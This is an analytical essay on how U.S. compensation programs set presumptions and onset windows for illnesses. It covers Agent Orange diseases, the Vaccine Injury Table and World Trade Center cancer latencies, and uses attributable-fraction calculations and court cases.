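The Academy first placed type 2 diabetes in the category of inadequate evidence. Then the Air Force's long-running study of the men who had flown the Operation Ranch Hand spray missions found that those with the highest dioxin levels were about one and a half times as likely to have diabetes as comparable airmen. The VA asked for a special review, and in 2000 the Academy moved diabetes up to limited or suggestive evidence. One reason for caution was that overweight people develop diabetes more often and also clear dioxin more slowly, so a high dioxin level may partly be a sign of being overweight. The Academy's committee thought any added risk was small compared with the effects of family history, obesity and inactivity. The VA nonetheless listed the disease in 2001, and Congress wrote it into the statute that December.

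If the Air Force's figure is right and reflects causation, dioxin accounts for about a third of the diabetes in the most heavily exposed airmen (0.5 / 1.5). Most ground troops had far less contact with the spray, so dioxin probably accounts for a much smaller share of their diabetes, but the presumption covers them equally.

Ischemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, took longer to list. The committee that wrote the Academy's 2006 update could not agree on how to categorize the evidence. The next committee placed it in the "limited or suggestive" category, because heart disease rose with dioxin exposure in some of the better studies and animal research suggested a plausible mechanism. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2010) made the listing final on August 31 of that year, together with Parkinson's disease and a group of leukemias. It expected the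 three additions to cost about $42 billion over ten years, most of it for heart disease. In 1996, it had estimated that benefits for prostate cancer would cost $65.3 million over six years.

The 2006 update found limited or suggestive evidence for hypertension, or high blood pressure. The same category of evidence later sufficed for heart disease, but the VA declined to list hypertension, and its 2010 regulation specifies that ischemic heart disease does not include it. In 2018 the Academy raised hypertension to sufficient evidence, partly because a study of Army Chemical Corps veterans had found it more often among men who had sprayed herbicides. The Secretary's duty to respond had already expired on September 30, 2015. Hypertension now had stronger evidence than heart disease had ever had, but it stayed off the list for almost four more years, until Congress added it through the PACT Act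 of 2022.

### The one-year limits

Three listed diseases have a latest-onset limit of one year after the last exposure: chloracne, porphyria cutanea tarda and early-onset peripheral neuropathy. Under *Disease Associated With Exposure to Certain Herbicide Agents* (1994), a final rule from the Department of Veterans Affairs, a Vietnam veteran's last exposure is presumed to be on the last day in the country. For a soldier who left Vietnam on March 10, 1969, the limit was therefore about March 10, 1970.

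Congress set the limit for chloracne at one year, compared with three months in the 1985 proposal. The VA chose the limit for neuropathy after asking the Academy to re-examine the disease's short-term forms. The Academy had little evidence, because researchers can seldom set up a controlled study in time to catch a condition that appears soon after an accident and then fades. Two case reports from the 1960s described nerve damage within days of exposure to 2,4-D, one of the two herbicides in Agent Orange, followed by recovery over months. After a chemical plant released dioxin over Seveso, Italy, in 1976, residents with signs of heavy exposure had 2.8 times the usual risk of nerve problems. Follow-up studies several years later found no excess of nerve problems among highly exposed people.

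The VA concluded from this that a one-year limit would cover every neuropathy that herbicides had caused. The limit also excluded many unrelated cases, since diabetes, alcoholism and other chemicals damage the same nerves. The VA further required the neuropathy to disappear within two years of onset. Every veteran had been out of Vietnam for at least two decades by 1996, and any neuropathy that met this definition had healed long before, so the VA estimated that the new presumption would cost nothing in benefits.

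The Academy later concluded that the damage can be permanent, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (2013) dropped the requirement of recovery but kept the one-year limit. A veteran with lasting nerve damage can now qualify by showing that it began within that limit, which is hard to do decades later. Some veterans have an easier route because the VA also compensates disabilities that result from a service-connected disease. A veteran whose diabetes, a listed disease, causes neuropathy at 65 can claim for the neuropathy on that basis.

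### The 30-year limit and its repeal

Respiratory cancers (those of the lung, bronchus, larynx and trachea) had a 30-year limit on onset from 1994 until the end of 2001. The VA defended this limit in its proposal to list the cancers, *Disease Associated with Exposure to Certain Herbicide Agents* (1994). It cited a study of steelworkers as evidence that chemically induced lung cancers appear within a definite period, and assumed that cancers caused by herbicides would too. It chose 30 years because that was about the longest recorded interval between herbicide exposure and a respiratory cancer.

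That second step was weak because a study cannot record an interval longer than its own follow-up. One of the two studies the VA cited had tracked workers for 34 years after an accident in 1953. The longest recorded interval therefore reflected when the research began as much as when the risk ended. The VA promised to change the limit if later studies showed it was wrong.

The limit had begun to exclude people by the mid-1990s. A veteran who left Vietnam in June 1968 and developed lung cancer in September 1998 was three months too late. Congress abolished the limit from January 1, 2002, without waiting for the results of a study it ordered on whether science could support any limit. The Academy had already warned in its 1998 update that it could not yet put an upper time limit on the effect.

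In 2004, the committee reported in the Institute of Medicine's *Veterans and Agent Orange* that the risk might rise as early as six years after exposure, but it could not tell when the risk ended. Among American chemical workers, the increase was greatest 20 years or more after exposure began. In an international study, death rates were no higher than expected 10 to 19 years after first exposure, but were 1.2 times the expected rate after 20 years. The Ranch Hand veterans' rate was 1.3 times the expected rate after 20 years or more. Many of the studies ended with the risk still raised.

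None of them measured time from the end of exposure, as the VA's limit did. That date is hard to fix for dioxin because the body stores it in fat and takes about 7.5 years to eliminate half, so a veteran still carries a quarter of the original amount 15 years after leaving Vietnam. Because dioxin appears to promote tumors rather than start them, the stored chemical could keep contributing to cancer throughout that time. The committee also looked at other causes of lung cancer and found that Chinese tin miners had a raised risk more than 50 years after their exposure to arsenic or radon ended. It concluded that it could not determine an upper limit and that dioxin's effects could last many decades.

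The committee established that nobody had data from which to choose a closing date. This does not prove that a cancer after 40 years is likely to come from herbicides. The evidence for any link between dioxin and respiratory cancer was still only limited or suggestive, and the increases were modest. Without data on when the risk ended, the VA had assumed that it did end, as it seemed to for other chemicals, and had treated the longest recorded interval as the limit, while Congress chose to set no limit.

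### Diseases of old age

As Vietnam veterans aged, the list came to include some of the most common illnesses of older American men. The Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission objected to paying every Vietnam veteran with diabetes or prostate cancer. When the VA later added heart disease, Senator Jim Webb, himself a Vietnam veteran, questioned whether so common a disease belonged on the list. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2014 that if the process did not change, conditions associated with age and lifestyle would be more likely to become presumptive. It noted that the VA did not have to consider how much exposure a veteran had or how long it lasted.

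In principle, the VA can rebut the presumption with affirmative evidence that the veteran was never exposed, or that a later illness, a later injury or the veteran's willful misconduct caused the disease. But the VA has no exposure records for individuals, so it usually cannot disprove exposure any more than the veteran can prove it.

Veterans reply that the government should bear the consequences of missing records. The Defense Department at first maintained that only a limited number of people, such as the spray crews, had been exposed. It acknowledged that ground troops had been too only after congressional auditors documented it in 1979. Congress ordered the VA to study the health effects that year, but the VA never designed the study and passed it to the Centers for Disease Control, which gave up in 1987. NVLSP's *Five Decades of VA Service Connection Presumptions* (2022), by the legal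 group whose lawyers brought the *Nehmer* case, adds that veterans often do not know which toxins they were exposed to or for how long. It reports that the VA denied almost 80 percent of claims over smoke from burn pits in later wars when no presumption applied. Some of those claims may have been unfounded, but the figure gives an idea of how veterans fare when each must prove causation alone.

In 1987 the Centers for Disease Control tested the blood of 646 ground troops who had served in heavily sprayed areas and 97 veterans who had never been to Vietnam. Both groups averaged about four parts per trillion of dioxin. This is fairly good evidence that the typical ground soldier absorbed little, which supports the critics. It is much less useful for identifying the soldiers who absorbed more, because a soldier who came home in 1968 would have kept only about a sixth of the extra dioxin by 1987.

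Missing records justify presuming exposure better than they justify listing a disease on weak evidence. With a perfect record of every soldier's dose, scientists would still have to decide whether dioxin causes diabetes. In 2008, the National Academies proposed a way to separate the two problems. *Using Statistical Evidence* (Majkowski and Aiosa, 2009) reports that the recommendation was to make causation the target, "not just association". Causation would only have had to be at least as likely as not, so the proposal would not have restored the 1985 standard. Veterans would still have received the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was evenly balanced, but an association that smoking or obesity probably explained would no longer have been enough.

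The Congressional Research Service described another option, imposing time limits on the ground that age and lifestyle matter more as the years pass. A limit would make the list more accurate only if the added risk from herbicides faded with time, and for dioxin the Institute of Medicine found no data showing when it does. If herbicides instead raised a veteran's risk of lung cancer by 30 percent at every age, the cancers they caused would increase steeply with age at the same rate as unrelated cancers, and the attributable fraction would stay at 0.3 / 1.3, or 23 percent. A limit at 30 years would then save money by excluding both kinds of cancer in the same proportion, without improving accuracy.

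## Setting the earliest and latest day of onset: the Vaccine Injury Table

The Vaccine Injury Table sets the kind of deadline for onset that the VA could not justify for lung cancer after herbicide exposure. Most of the table's injuries begin within hours or weeks of an injection, so researchers can compare the number of cases after vaccination with the number expected without it. But the evidence ranges from studies of millions of people to a handful of case reports, and for some entries there is no good evidence that the vaccine causes the injury.

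The entries below come from the current table in the Code of Federal Regulations. The first symptom must occur within the window, even if the diagnosis comes much later. If the person already had the condition, the first sign of a significant worsening must occur within the window.

| Injury | Vaccine | Onset window |
|---|---|---|
| Fainting | Most injected vaccines | Within 1 hour |
| Anaphylaxis | Tetanus, influenza and seven other groups | Within 4 hours |
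| Shoulder injury | Vaccines injected into the muscle of the upper arm | Within 48 hours |
| Encephalopathy or encephalitis (brain dysfunction or inflammation) | Pertussis (whooping cough) | Within 72 hours |
| Encephalopathy or encephalitis | Measles, mumps and rubella | 5 to 15 days |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome (a sudden paralysis) | Seasonal influenza | 3 to 42 days |
| Chickenpox that spreads beyond the area of the injection | Chickenpox | 7 to 42 days, or no limit if a laboratory finds the vaccine strain |
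| Shingles | Chickenpox | No limit, but a laboratory must find the vaccine strain |

### Why the limits differ

Anaphylaxis has the best-understood timing. The immune system reacts to an ingredient such as gelatin, generally within minutes, and most patients have symptoms within four hours. This explanation and most of the reasoning behind the current windows come from HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2015), a proposed rule that the agency finalized in 2017. Anaphylaxis follows only about 1 to 10 of every million doses, but the reaction is so distinctive and quick that the Institute of Medicine could infer a causal link from case reports in its 2012 review. For meningococcal vaccines, it relied on a single report of a reaction 30 minutes after the injection.

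Fainting has an even shorter window of one hour because the act of injection seems to cause it, whatever the vaccine contains. Most people who faint recover at once, but a fall or car crash can cause a fracture or brain injury, and the program compensates those lasting effects.

The two windows for encephalopathy differ because the vaccines contain different things. The old whole-cell pertussis vaccine contained bacterial toxins, some of which can damage nerves. Toxins can act as soon as they enter the body, so that window has no minimum delay. The measles vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that needs several days to multiply, so an illness on the second day probably has another cause. Congress's original 1986 table, printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, set no minimum delay for the measles vaccine either and accepted any encephalopathy in the first 15 days after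 vaccination.

The Table sets exact limits on onset even where it is doubtful that the vaccine ever causes the illness. A British study found some evidence of acute neurological illness in the week after whole-cell pertussis vaccination, but a later study found no connection. By 2000, American doctors had replaced that vaccine with an acellular one, which lacks most of the bacterial proteins. HRSA knew of no adequate study showing that the acellular vaccine causes encephalopathy, and the Institute of Medicine found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link for either the acellular or the measles vaccine. Both windows therefore reflect when the illness would begin if the vaccine caused it.

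HRSA kept both entries partly because of principles its advisory commission had adopted in 2006. The commission wanted the table to be scientifically and medically credible, but where credible evidence both supported and opposed a change, it wanted the agency to decide in favor of petitioners whenever possible. This second principle is important when evidence is scarce, and the Institute of Medicine had found the evidence inadequate for 135 of the 158 vaccine-injury pairs it examined.

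### Entries that need no window

Five entries set no interval, and for three of them a laboratory can identify the cause. The chickenpox vaccine, for example, contains a live strain that tests can distinguish from the wild virus. The Institute of Medicine reviewed 550 reports of a widespread chickenpox rash after vaccination in which laboratories had tried to identify the virus. The laboratories found the wild virus in 210 cases and the vaccine strain in 125, and the results were inconclusive in the rest.

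The vaccine had caused 37 percent of the 335 cases with a clear result. This attributable fraction comes from testing individual patients, which is impossible for most injuries in the table. It applies only to reported and tested cases, but it gives an idea of how often an illness after vaccination has another cause. A positive test for the vaccine strain makes the date of onset irrelevant, and a positive test for the wild virus defeats the presumption even if the rash appeared on the most plausible day.

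When nobody has identified the strain, the table uses the window of 7 to 42 days instead. This suits people with healthy immune systems, whose reported cases all began within 42 days, better than people with weakened immune systems, for whom one report described onset up to 87 days after vaccination. A patient with a weakened immune system who falls ill on day 60 needs a laboratory result to benefit from the presumption. For measles disease in such patients, HRSA extended the equivalent limit from six months to twelve because reported cases of a rare brain infection had begun from 8 days to 11 months after vaccination.

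Shingles has no substitute window. After chickenpox or a chickenpox vaccination, the virus can lie dormant near the spinal cord for decades before reactivating. The date of onset is therefore almost no help in identifying which virus is responsible, so the table requires a laboratory to find the vaccine strain. The two remaining entries without an interval cover "community cases" of polio, in which a person catches the live oral vaccine's virus from someone else. That person may never have received the vaccine, so there may be no vaccination date to count from.

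### What the definitions add

Every injury in the table has a medical definition, and a claimant who falls ill within the onset window but does not meet the definition gets no presumption. Like a short window, a strict definition excludes unrelated cases. It lowers the background rate, since fewer people have the condition as defined.

Suppose Elena first notices weakness in her legs 20 days after an influenza vaccination and keeps getting weaker for ten weeks. Her onset is well inside the window, but the definition of Guillain-Barré syndrome also requires the weakness to peak between 12 hours and 28 days after the first symptom. Her doctors diagnose chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy, a slower nerve disease that the definition excludes by name, so she would have to bring an off-list claim.

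Definitions can be just as strict about evidence. For chronic arthritis after a rubella vaccine, a doctor must have recorded the swelling within 30 days of its onset, and the patient needs proof of an antibody response to rubella. For encephalopathy, a child under 18 months must have had significantly reduced consciousness for at least 24 hours, and the change in mental or neurological state must last six months. Inconsolable crying and seizures are not enough on their own. Intussusception is a bowel obstruction that can follow rotavirus vaccination within 1 to 21 days. For this injury, the presumption covers only the first two doses and excludes children who had certain infections in the previous 14 days.

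The definition of SIRVA, a shoulder injury related to vaccination, has four requirements. The person must have had no earlier problem in that shoulder that would explain the symptoms, the pain must begin within 48 hours of vaccination, the pain and stiffness must be limited to the vaccinated shoulder, and no other condition may explain them. One member of the public objected that real injuries can cause pain that spreads to the neck or upper back. HRSA replied in its final rule, *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2017), that shoulder injuries with other causes are common, so the definition had to describe one clearly linked to an injection. This is a fair reason for a narrow definition, but it does not answer the objection that the definition leaves out some people injured by the needle.

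The table's wording can also affect who has the burden of proof on other causes. Once a petitioner meets the table's terms, the government has to show that something else caused the injury. But for a shoulder injury, one of the terms is that there is no other explanation, so the petitioner seems to have to rule out other causes first. The encephalopathy exclusions favor the petitioner more, because they apply only "if it is shown" that something else caused the condition.

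### The evidence for the shoulder window

HRSA added shoulder injury to the table in 2017, based mainly on claims filed with the program. Its medical reviewers had found more than 30 cases of severe, persistent shoulder pain that began soon after a vaccination. In a published series drawn from the program's claims, 93 percent of patients had pain within 24 hours, and 54 percent immediately. A separate report described two patients whose symptoms began within 48 hours. HRSA did not explain why it chose 48 hours instead of 24, but the longer limit covers both reports and gives petitioners some margin.

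The injury probably occurs when the needle goes in too high or too deep and damages the shoulder or delivers the vaccine into the bursa, a fluid-filled sac under the deltoid muscle. The resulting inflammation should cause pain immediately or within about a day. The Institute of Medicine found convincing evidence that injections can cause deltoid bursitis, an inflammation of that sac. HRSA went further and covered other diagnoses that appeared in the claims, such as tendonitis and frozen shoulder.

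Because the needle causes the shoulder injury, the presumption does not cover nasal sprays, needle-free jet injectors or an influenza vaccine given with a needle only 1.5 millimeters long. HRSA listed shoulder injury for measles and chickenpox vaccines even though nobody then made a version for injection into muscle. The table would therefore not need amending if a manufacturer introduced one.

The onset figures are weaker evidence than they look. The series had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many people develop shoulder pain by coincidence in the two days after a vaccination. The series also favored early onset, because someone whose shoulder started to hurt a week later would be less likely to blame the injection and file a claim. The mechanism supports the short window better than the percentages do. HHS later tried to remove the injury from the table.

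### The evidence for the Guillain-Barré window

In Guillain-Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Most patients recover, but some have permanent disabilities and some die. The syndrome often follows an infection, and 3,000 to 4,000 Americans develop it each year. So when the government vaccinated over 40 million people against swine influenza in late 1976, some of them were certain to develop it soon afterwards.

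*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* describes how epidemiologists had to determine whether there were more cases than expected, and whether the increase was real or came from doctors looking harder. The consensus was that the excess was real. A study that HRSA cites found 9.2 times the usual risk in the six weeks after vaccination. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which comes to roughly 450 cases among the more than 45 million recipients. The expected epidemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign in December.

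Later vaccines have shown much smaller effects or none. A large study of the 1992–93 and 1993–94 influenza seasons suggested about one extra case per million people vaccinated. Researchers combined American data on 23 million recipients of the 2009 pandemic vaccine and found 1.6 extra cases per million, or about 37 in all. The result held across different age groups, definitions of the illness and time windows.

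The program covers seasonal flu vaccines but did not cover the 2009 vaccine. HRSA acknowledged that it had no scientific evidence that current seasonal vaccines cause Guillain-Barré syndrome (GBS), and the Institute of Medicine found the evidence inadequate to show whether they do. HRSA still listed the injury because manufacturers change the strains from year to year, and monitoring sensitive enough to detect one extra case per million is unlikely to take place every season. The agency expected to compensate "numerous instances of GBS that are not vaccine-related" under the presumption.

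The window opens at three days because the immune system needs at least that long to produce the disease. It closes at 42 days, which matches the six-week period in which the studies had counted cases. Researchers chose that period before they looked at the results, so it is not evidence that the risk ends on day 42. A study that compares the first six weeks with later weeks counts any late vaccine injury as a background case. The VA's old 30-year limit for respiratory cancers also depended on how long researchers had looked. The vaccine limit has better support, because the evidence of excess cases comes from those six weeks and the known cases cluster well before day 42.

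### Calculating the attributable fraction

The formula E / (E + bT) applies here too. A reasonable estimate of E, the number of cases the vaccine caused, is the 1990s figure of one per million doses.

The background rate is harder to determine. The 1990s study found 0.87 cases per million adults in six weeks, or about 7.6 per million a year. *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza* gives a rate of about 20 per million a year. HRSA's count of 3,000 to 4,000 American cases works out to 9 to 13 per million a year. A rate of 15 is therefore plausible but far from certain.

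The window from day 3 to day 42 lasts 40 days, in which a million people would have 15 × 40 / 365, or 1.64, background cases. With one excess case per million, the attributable fraction is 1 / (1 + 1.64), or 38 percent. If the window lasted a year, there would be 15 background cases and the fraction would fall to 1 / 16, or about 6 percent. For a vaccine like the one used in 1976, with ten excess cases per million, the 40-day fraction is 10 / 11.64, or 86 percent. These figures assume that all the excess cases begin inside the window.

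The result depends heavily on the background rate chosen, especially when the vaccine causes few cases. The last row of the next table uses the rate among Koreans aged 65 and over, from *Incidence of Guillain-Barré Syndrome Is Not Associated with Influenza Vaccination*.

| Background cases per million a year | 1 excess case, 40 days | 1 excess case, one year | 10 excess cases, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
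| 7.6 (American adults, 1990s study) | 55% | 12% | 92% |
| 15 (round figure) | 38% | 6% | 86% |
| 20 (general estimate) | 31% | 5% | 82% |
| 41.5 (Koreans aged 65 and over) | 18% | 2% | 69% |

The vaccine probably caused a case inside the 40-day window if the lowest background rate is right, but probably did not if any of the other three is. Children have an even lower background rate. *Pharmacovigilance-based 12-year post-marketing safety analysis of quadrivalent influenza vaccines in children* cites 3.4 to 6.9 cases per million a year. At those rates, if the vaccine adds one case per million, it caused 57 to 73 percent of the cases in the window. The same window can therefore be right about a child's case but wrong about an older person's, unless the vaccine also causes more cases in older people.

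Some studies instead report a relative risk, which is the risk after vaccination as a multiple of the usual risk. The calculation is then the same as for radiation. For 1976 it gives 8.2 / 9.2, or 89 percent, close to the 86 percent above. The two figures come from different measurements, so their agreement is reassuring.

The fraction is also uncertain in studies of later vaccines. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* covers 176 Italian patients and reports a relative risk of 2.1, which implies that the vaccine caused 52 percent of the cases in the six-week window. The confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 3.9, so the true fraction could plausibly be between 9 and 74 percent. The Korean study found no association between influenza vaccination and the syndrome, which would make the fraction zero.

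Background rates can also change with the season. People receive influenza vaccines at about the time of year when they catch the respiratory infections that can lead to Guillain-Barré syndrome. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, a study of seven European countries, found a relative risk of 3.5, which implies an attributable fraction of 71 percent. Adjusting for calendar time lowered the relative risk to 2.0 and the fraction to 50 percent. A calculation that spreads the background cases evenly over the year would therefore overstate the share of cases attributable to the vaccine.

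The same formula shows why a few case reports can be enough for anaphylaxis. Suppose that 500 people in a million have anaphylaxis each year from causes other than the vaccine. For every million doses, 0.23 cases would then occur by coincidence in the four hours after vaccination. If the vaccine causes one more case per million doses, it accounts for 1 / 1.23, or 81 percent, of the cases in that window. The original table's 24-hour limit would raise the number of coincidental cases to 1.37 and lower the vaccine's share to 42 percent, while adding hardly any real vaccine reactions.

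### Choosing when to close the window

The fraction for a whole window is an average, so it can stay high even when the vaccine caused few of the cases in the final week. With ten excess cases per million and a background rate of 15 per million a year, the average would stay above 50 percent for almost 35 weeks, even if every vaccine injury began in the first six. A rule-maker deciding whether to add another week needs the fraction for that week alone.

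If a given week has e excess cases and b background cases, the vaccine caused e / (e + b) of the cases that began that week. This is more than half only when e is greater than b. A rule that pays when the vaccine is the more likely cause therefore ends the window when the excess risk falls below the background risk.

The next table applies this rule to two hypothetical vaccines, with a background rate of 0.29 cases per million people per week. One vaccine causes ten cases per million doses and the other causes one. Both cause injuries on the same schedule, peaking in the second and third weeks.

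| Week of onset | Share of vaccine injuries that begin then | Attributable fraction, 10 excess cases | Attributable fraction, 1 excess case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 2 | 35% | 92% | 55% |
| 3 | 30% | 91% | 51% |
| 4 | 15% | 84% | 34% |
| 5 | 7% | 71% | 20% |
| 6 | 3% | 51% | 9% |
| All six weeks | 100% | 85% | 37% |

The rule accepts onset in any of the six weeks for the more harmful vaccine, but only in the second and third weeks for the safer one, which excludes 35 percent of the people the safer vaccine injured. The latency is the same for both vaccines, so the right length for a window depends on how often the exposure causes the injury as well as on how long the injury takes to appear.

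A legislature may have good reasons to be more generous than the 50 percent rule, which treats refusing an injured person as exactly as bad as paying someone whose illness had another cause. If the legislature considers the refusal k times worse, it should extend the window for as long as e is greater than b / k. For the safer vaccine, a k of three would justify a four-week window and a k of ten the full six weeks. HRSA did not calculate its window this way, but six weeks for an influenza vaccine that causes at most about one case per million makes sense only if wrongful refusals are considered much worse than wrongful payments. Congress also had a practical reason to be generous, since people who receive compensation have less reason to sue the manufacturers.

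Another reason is that nobody can accurately measure the excess in the last weeks. The American studies of the 2009 vaccine covered 23 million people and found about 37 excess cases. If 3 percent of those cases began in the sixth week, that would be about one patient, too few for any statistical method to show reliably whether the excess had fallen below the background by then.

Researchers have better data on timing for a vaccine against RSV, a respiratory virus. *Assessing the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome in older adults* examines 83 people in England who developed the syndrome after receiving it, 48 of them within 42 days. By comparing this period with later weeks, the researchers estimated that the vaccine had caused 33.6 of the 48 cases, or 70 percent. Most of the added risk fell between days 8 and 21. If four-fifths of the cases caused by the vaccine began in those two weeks, a window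 covering only that period would raise the share to about 85 percent but exclude about seven people whom the vaccine had injured.

### Choosing when to open the window

The window should open just before the earliest case the exposure could have caused. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, the choice of start date has little effect on accuracy, because starting on the day of vaccination instead of day 3 would lower the fraction only from 38 to 36 percent. The choice matters much more for cancer, where the start date can exclude years of cases and scientists seldom know when a tumor began.

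The World Trade Center Health Program has published the most explicit method for setting such a limit. By law it must consider the order in which exposure and symptoms occurred, so it requires a minimum latency between a person's first exposure after the attacks and the diagnosis of cancer. *Minimum Latency & Types or Categories of Cancer* (Howard, 2012), a policy by the program's administrator, ranks the possible kinds of evidence from best to worst. The following table shows the resulting minimum latencies as of the 2015 revision.

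| Order of preference | Kind of evidence | Minimum latency that Howard based on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed latencies for a substance present after the attacks | None |
| 2 | Recommendations from an authoritative scientific body | Childhood cancers, 1 year |
| 3 | Observed latencies for another substance, preferably a similar one | Mesothelioma (a cancer linked to asbestos), 11 years |
| 4 | Statistical models | Most other solid cancers, 4 years; thyroid cancer, 2.5 years; leukemia and other blood cancers, 0.4 years |

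The data were best for mesothelioma. The dust in New York contained one form of asbestos, for which Howard found latencies in only a few individuals, so he used research on mixed forms. A review of 21 studies covered 1,105 cases with a median latency of 32 years. Only 4 percent of patients were diagnosed less than 20 years after first exposure, and the shortest interval was 11 years, which Howard used as the minimum. A 20-year limit would have excluded about 44 of the 1,105 people, all with cancers that the researchers attributed to asbestos.

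This kind of minimum depends heavily on study size, because a larger group is more likely to include an unusually early case. The policy therefore requires a population large enough to give a reasonable estimate of the lower end of the range. If researchers had followed only 20 of those patients, they might well have seen no latency under 20 years and set the limit far too late.

For most cancers, Howard had to rely on models. In one type of model, researchers leave out exposure in the last few years before diagnosis, because exposure after a tumor has formed cannot have started it. They try several intervals and keep the one that gives the strongest link between exposure and cancer. This method produced an estimate of 15 years for formaldehyde and cancer of the upper throat. The best-fitting interval may be closer to a typical latency than to the shortest possible one, so using it could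 set the opening edge too late.

The other type is the models scientists use to estimate the lifetime risk of cancer from low doses of radiation. The limits for solid, thyroid and blood cancers all come from these models. Howard justified the comparison by arguing that most solid tumors develop through shared mechanisms, whatever started them. When models gave different answers, he chose the shortest latency, so that uncertainty would favor the patient.

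The minimum for blood cancers, 0.4 years or 146 days, is especially generous. The other estimates that Howard cited for leukemia started at 1.5 years, and RECA requires two years for leukemia after fallout. Someone who developed leukemia a year after exposure would therefore meet the time requirement in New York but not in Utah, although the New York minimum comes from research on radiation.

The four-year minimum for solid cancers still excludes people. EHN's *Families push for cancer benefits decades after 9/11 exposure* summarizes a New York Times report on relatives of people whose cancers appeared too early to qualify. Matt Skiba, whose father David was among them, argued that anyone who had helped at the site deserved recognition. Like the case for paying downwinders for having been put at risk, this argument would cover people who never fell ill. The WTC Health Program revised its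 latency policy in March 2025, according to its *Policies and Procedures*. The policy sets no minimum interval for new disorders of the airways and digestive tract.

A family might argue more narrowly that a rescuer who breathed in far more dust than others could have developed cancer sooner. Howard considered this and found only a few relevant studies. They showed that heavier exposure causes cancer in more people, but did not support the idea that it shortens latency.

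## Deciding claims inside and outside the window

An official can apply an onset window in minutes if someone recorded the day the illness began, but often there is no such record, and the window is harder to apply when the date is hard to prove. People with a sore shoulder may wait weeks before seeing a doctor, and some Vietnam veterans first sought treatment for numb feet long after they came home. The three programs also differ in what the government may prove in response to a claim and in what they offer people who fall ill outside the window.

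### Proving when a vaccine injury began

A vaccine claim starts with a petition and the petitioner's medical records. HRSA's medical staff review the records, and HHS may then concede that the petitioner should receive compensation. If it does not, a special master holds telephone conferences with the lawyers and makes sure the record is complete. The special master can recommend an alternative such as mediation, hold a hearing, or decide on the documents alone (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

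The petitioner must prove each required fact by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Under the U.S. Code, a special master cannot award compensation on the petitioner's word unless medical records or a medical opinion support it. But the same section allows a special master to find that the first symptom came within the window even if nobody recorded it or a record dates it outside the window. The petitioner must still show that the symptom probably occurred within the window.

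This provision is especially useful for shoulder injuries, which must begin within 48 hours of vaccination. Suppose Nadia gets a flu shot on October 6 and her shoulder hurts that night. She expects the pain to pass and doesn't see her doctor until December 15. The doctor writes "shoulder pain for two months", which, taken literally, puts the onset on October 15, a week too late. In January a physical therapist writes that the pain began on the day of the shot, and Nadia's husband remembers that she couldn't lift a suitcase that weekend. A special master could accept this evidence, since "two months" in a doctor's note is usually an estimate.

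HHS might answer that Nadia saw the same doctor about a cough on October 20 and did not mention her shoulder. Special masters tend to give more weight to notes made during treatment than to a claimant's later memories. The case has become a dispute about memory, even though the 48-hour limit looks mechanical. The pharmacy recorded the date of vaccination, but the date of the first pain may be uncertain by a week or more.

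Symptoms that began before the vaccination cause a different problem. Margaret Whitecotton was nearly four months old when she received a vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus on August 18, 1975. She had seizures that evening and the next morning, within the three days the table then allowed for encephalopathy. But the special master found that her head had been abnormally small before the vaccination, which was a sign of an existing brain disorder. The Federal Circuit ruled for her family anyway, because it thought any symptom inside the window was enough.

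The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Shalala v. Whitecotton* (1995). The act requires the "first symptom or manifestation of the onset" to fall within the window, and an injury cannot have two onsets. A claimant must therefore also show that no sign of the injury appeared before the vaccination. In effect, every claim of a new injury requires an onset no earlier than the vaccination, even under the many table entries that set no earliest time for onset.

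A child with an existing condition can still claim that the vaccine made it significantly worse. Justice O'Connor pointed out that the Federal Circuit's reading would have made this separate rule pointless, because every child with a symptom inside the window would have had an onset claim. The special master had rejected the aggravation claim too, finding that the seizures did not continue and that Margaret's later condition was what one would expect from her small head. O'Connor's account is less clear-cut, since she wrote that Margaret had no seizures before the vaccination and intermittent ones for five years afterwards. The Court left the aggravation claim open. Because her parents had applied in 1990, the special master had to reconstruct a baby's health from 15 years earlier.

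Some claims also fail because the injury doesn't meet the table's medical definition. In a 2012 case at the Court of Federal Claims, a child named Isabela appeared to have had seizures after vaccination, but the special master found that she had not had an encephalopathy, as defined in the table, within 72 hours. She therefore had to prove causation. Her strongest evidence came from two doctors who had treated her, but at the hearing her pediatric neurologist backed away from the opinion that vaccines had caused her condition, and she lost.

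### Rebutting a listed claim

The National Academies describe two strengths of presumption. The weaker kind requires the other side only to produce some contrary evidence, while the stronger also requires it to persuade the decision-maker. The vaccine table creates the stronger kind, so HHS must prove an unrelated cause by a preponderance of the evidence.

The U.S. Code gives infections, toxins, trauma and metabolic disturbances as examples of unrelated causes. HHS has to show that one of them was "principally responsible" in the particular case, not just that such causes are common.

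Ronald White's claim is a recent example. He received an influenza vaccine on November 1, 2017, and developed sudden weakness 39 days later, on December 10, three days before the window for Guillain-Barré syndrome closed. He also had a respiratory infection, and on December 14 a sample from his lungs grew *Haemophilus influenzae*, a bacterium that does not cause influenza despite its name. At least 14 of the people who treated him linked his Guillain-Barré syndrome to the infection, and none of them suggested the vaccine at the time.

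The special master agreed that White had made his initial case but found that the infection was the only substantial cause. The Federal Circuit upheld the decision in *White v. HHS* (2025). White objected that HHS had not shown how the bacterium could cause the syndrome. The court said that HHS, like a petitioner, did not have to prove a specific biological mechanism. HHS could rely on evidence such as a study in which six patients with the syndrome had raised antibodies to the bacterium, compared with one person in the control group.

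HHS also had to show that the infection came at a plausible time. The special master thought ten days was long enough for an immune reaction, by analogy with a case in which the interval was twelve days. The ten-day figure came from what White told the hospital. Five days earlier, he had told a clinic that his symptoms were two days old, which would make the interval seven days. So proof of another cause can depend on the same kind of uncertain date as proof of a vaccine injury.

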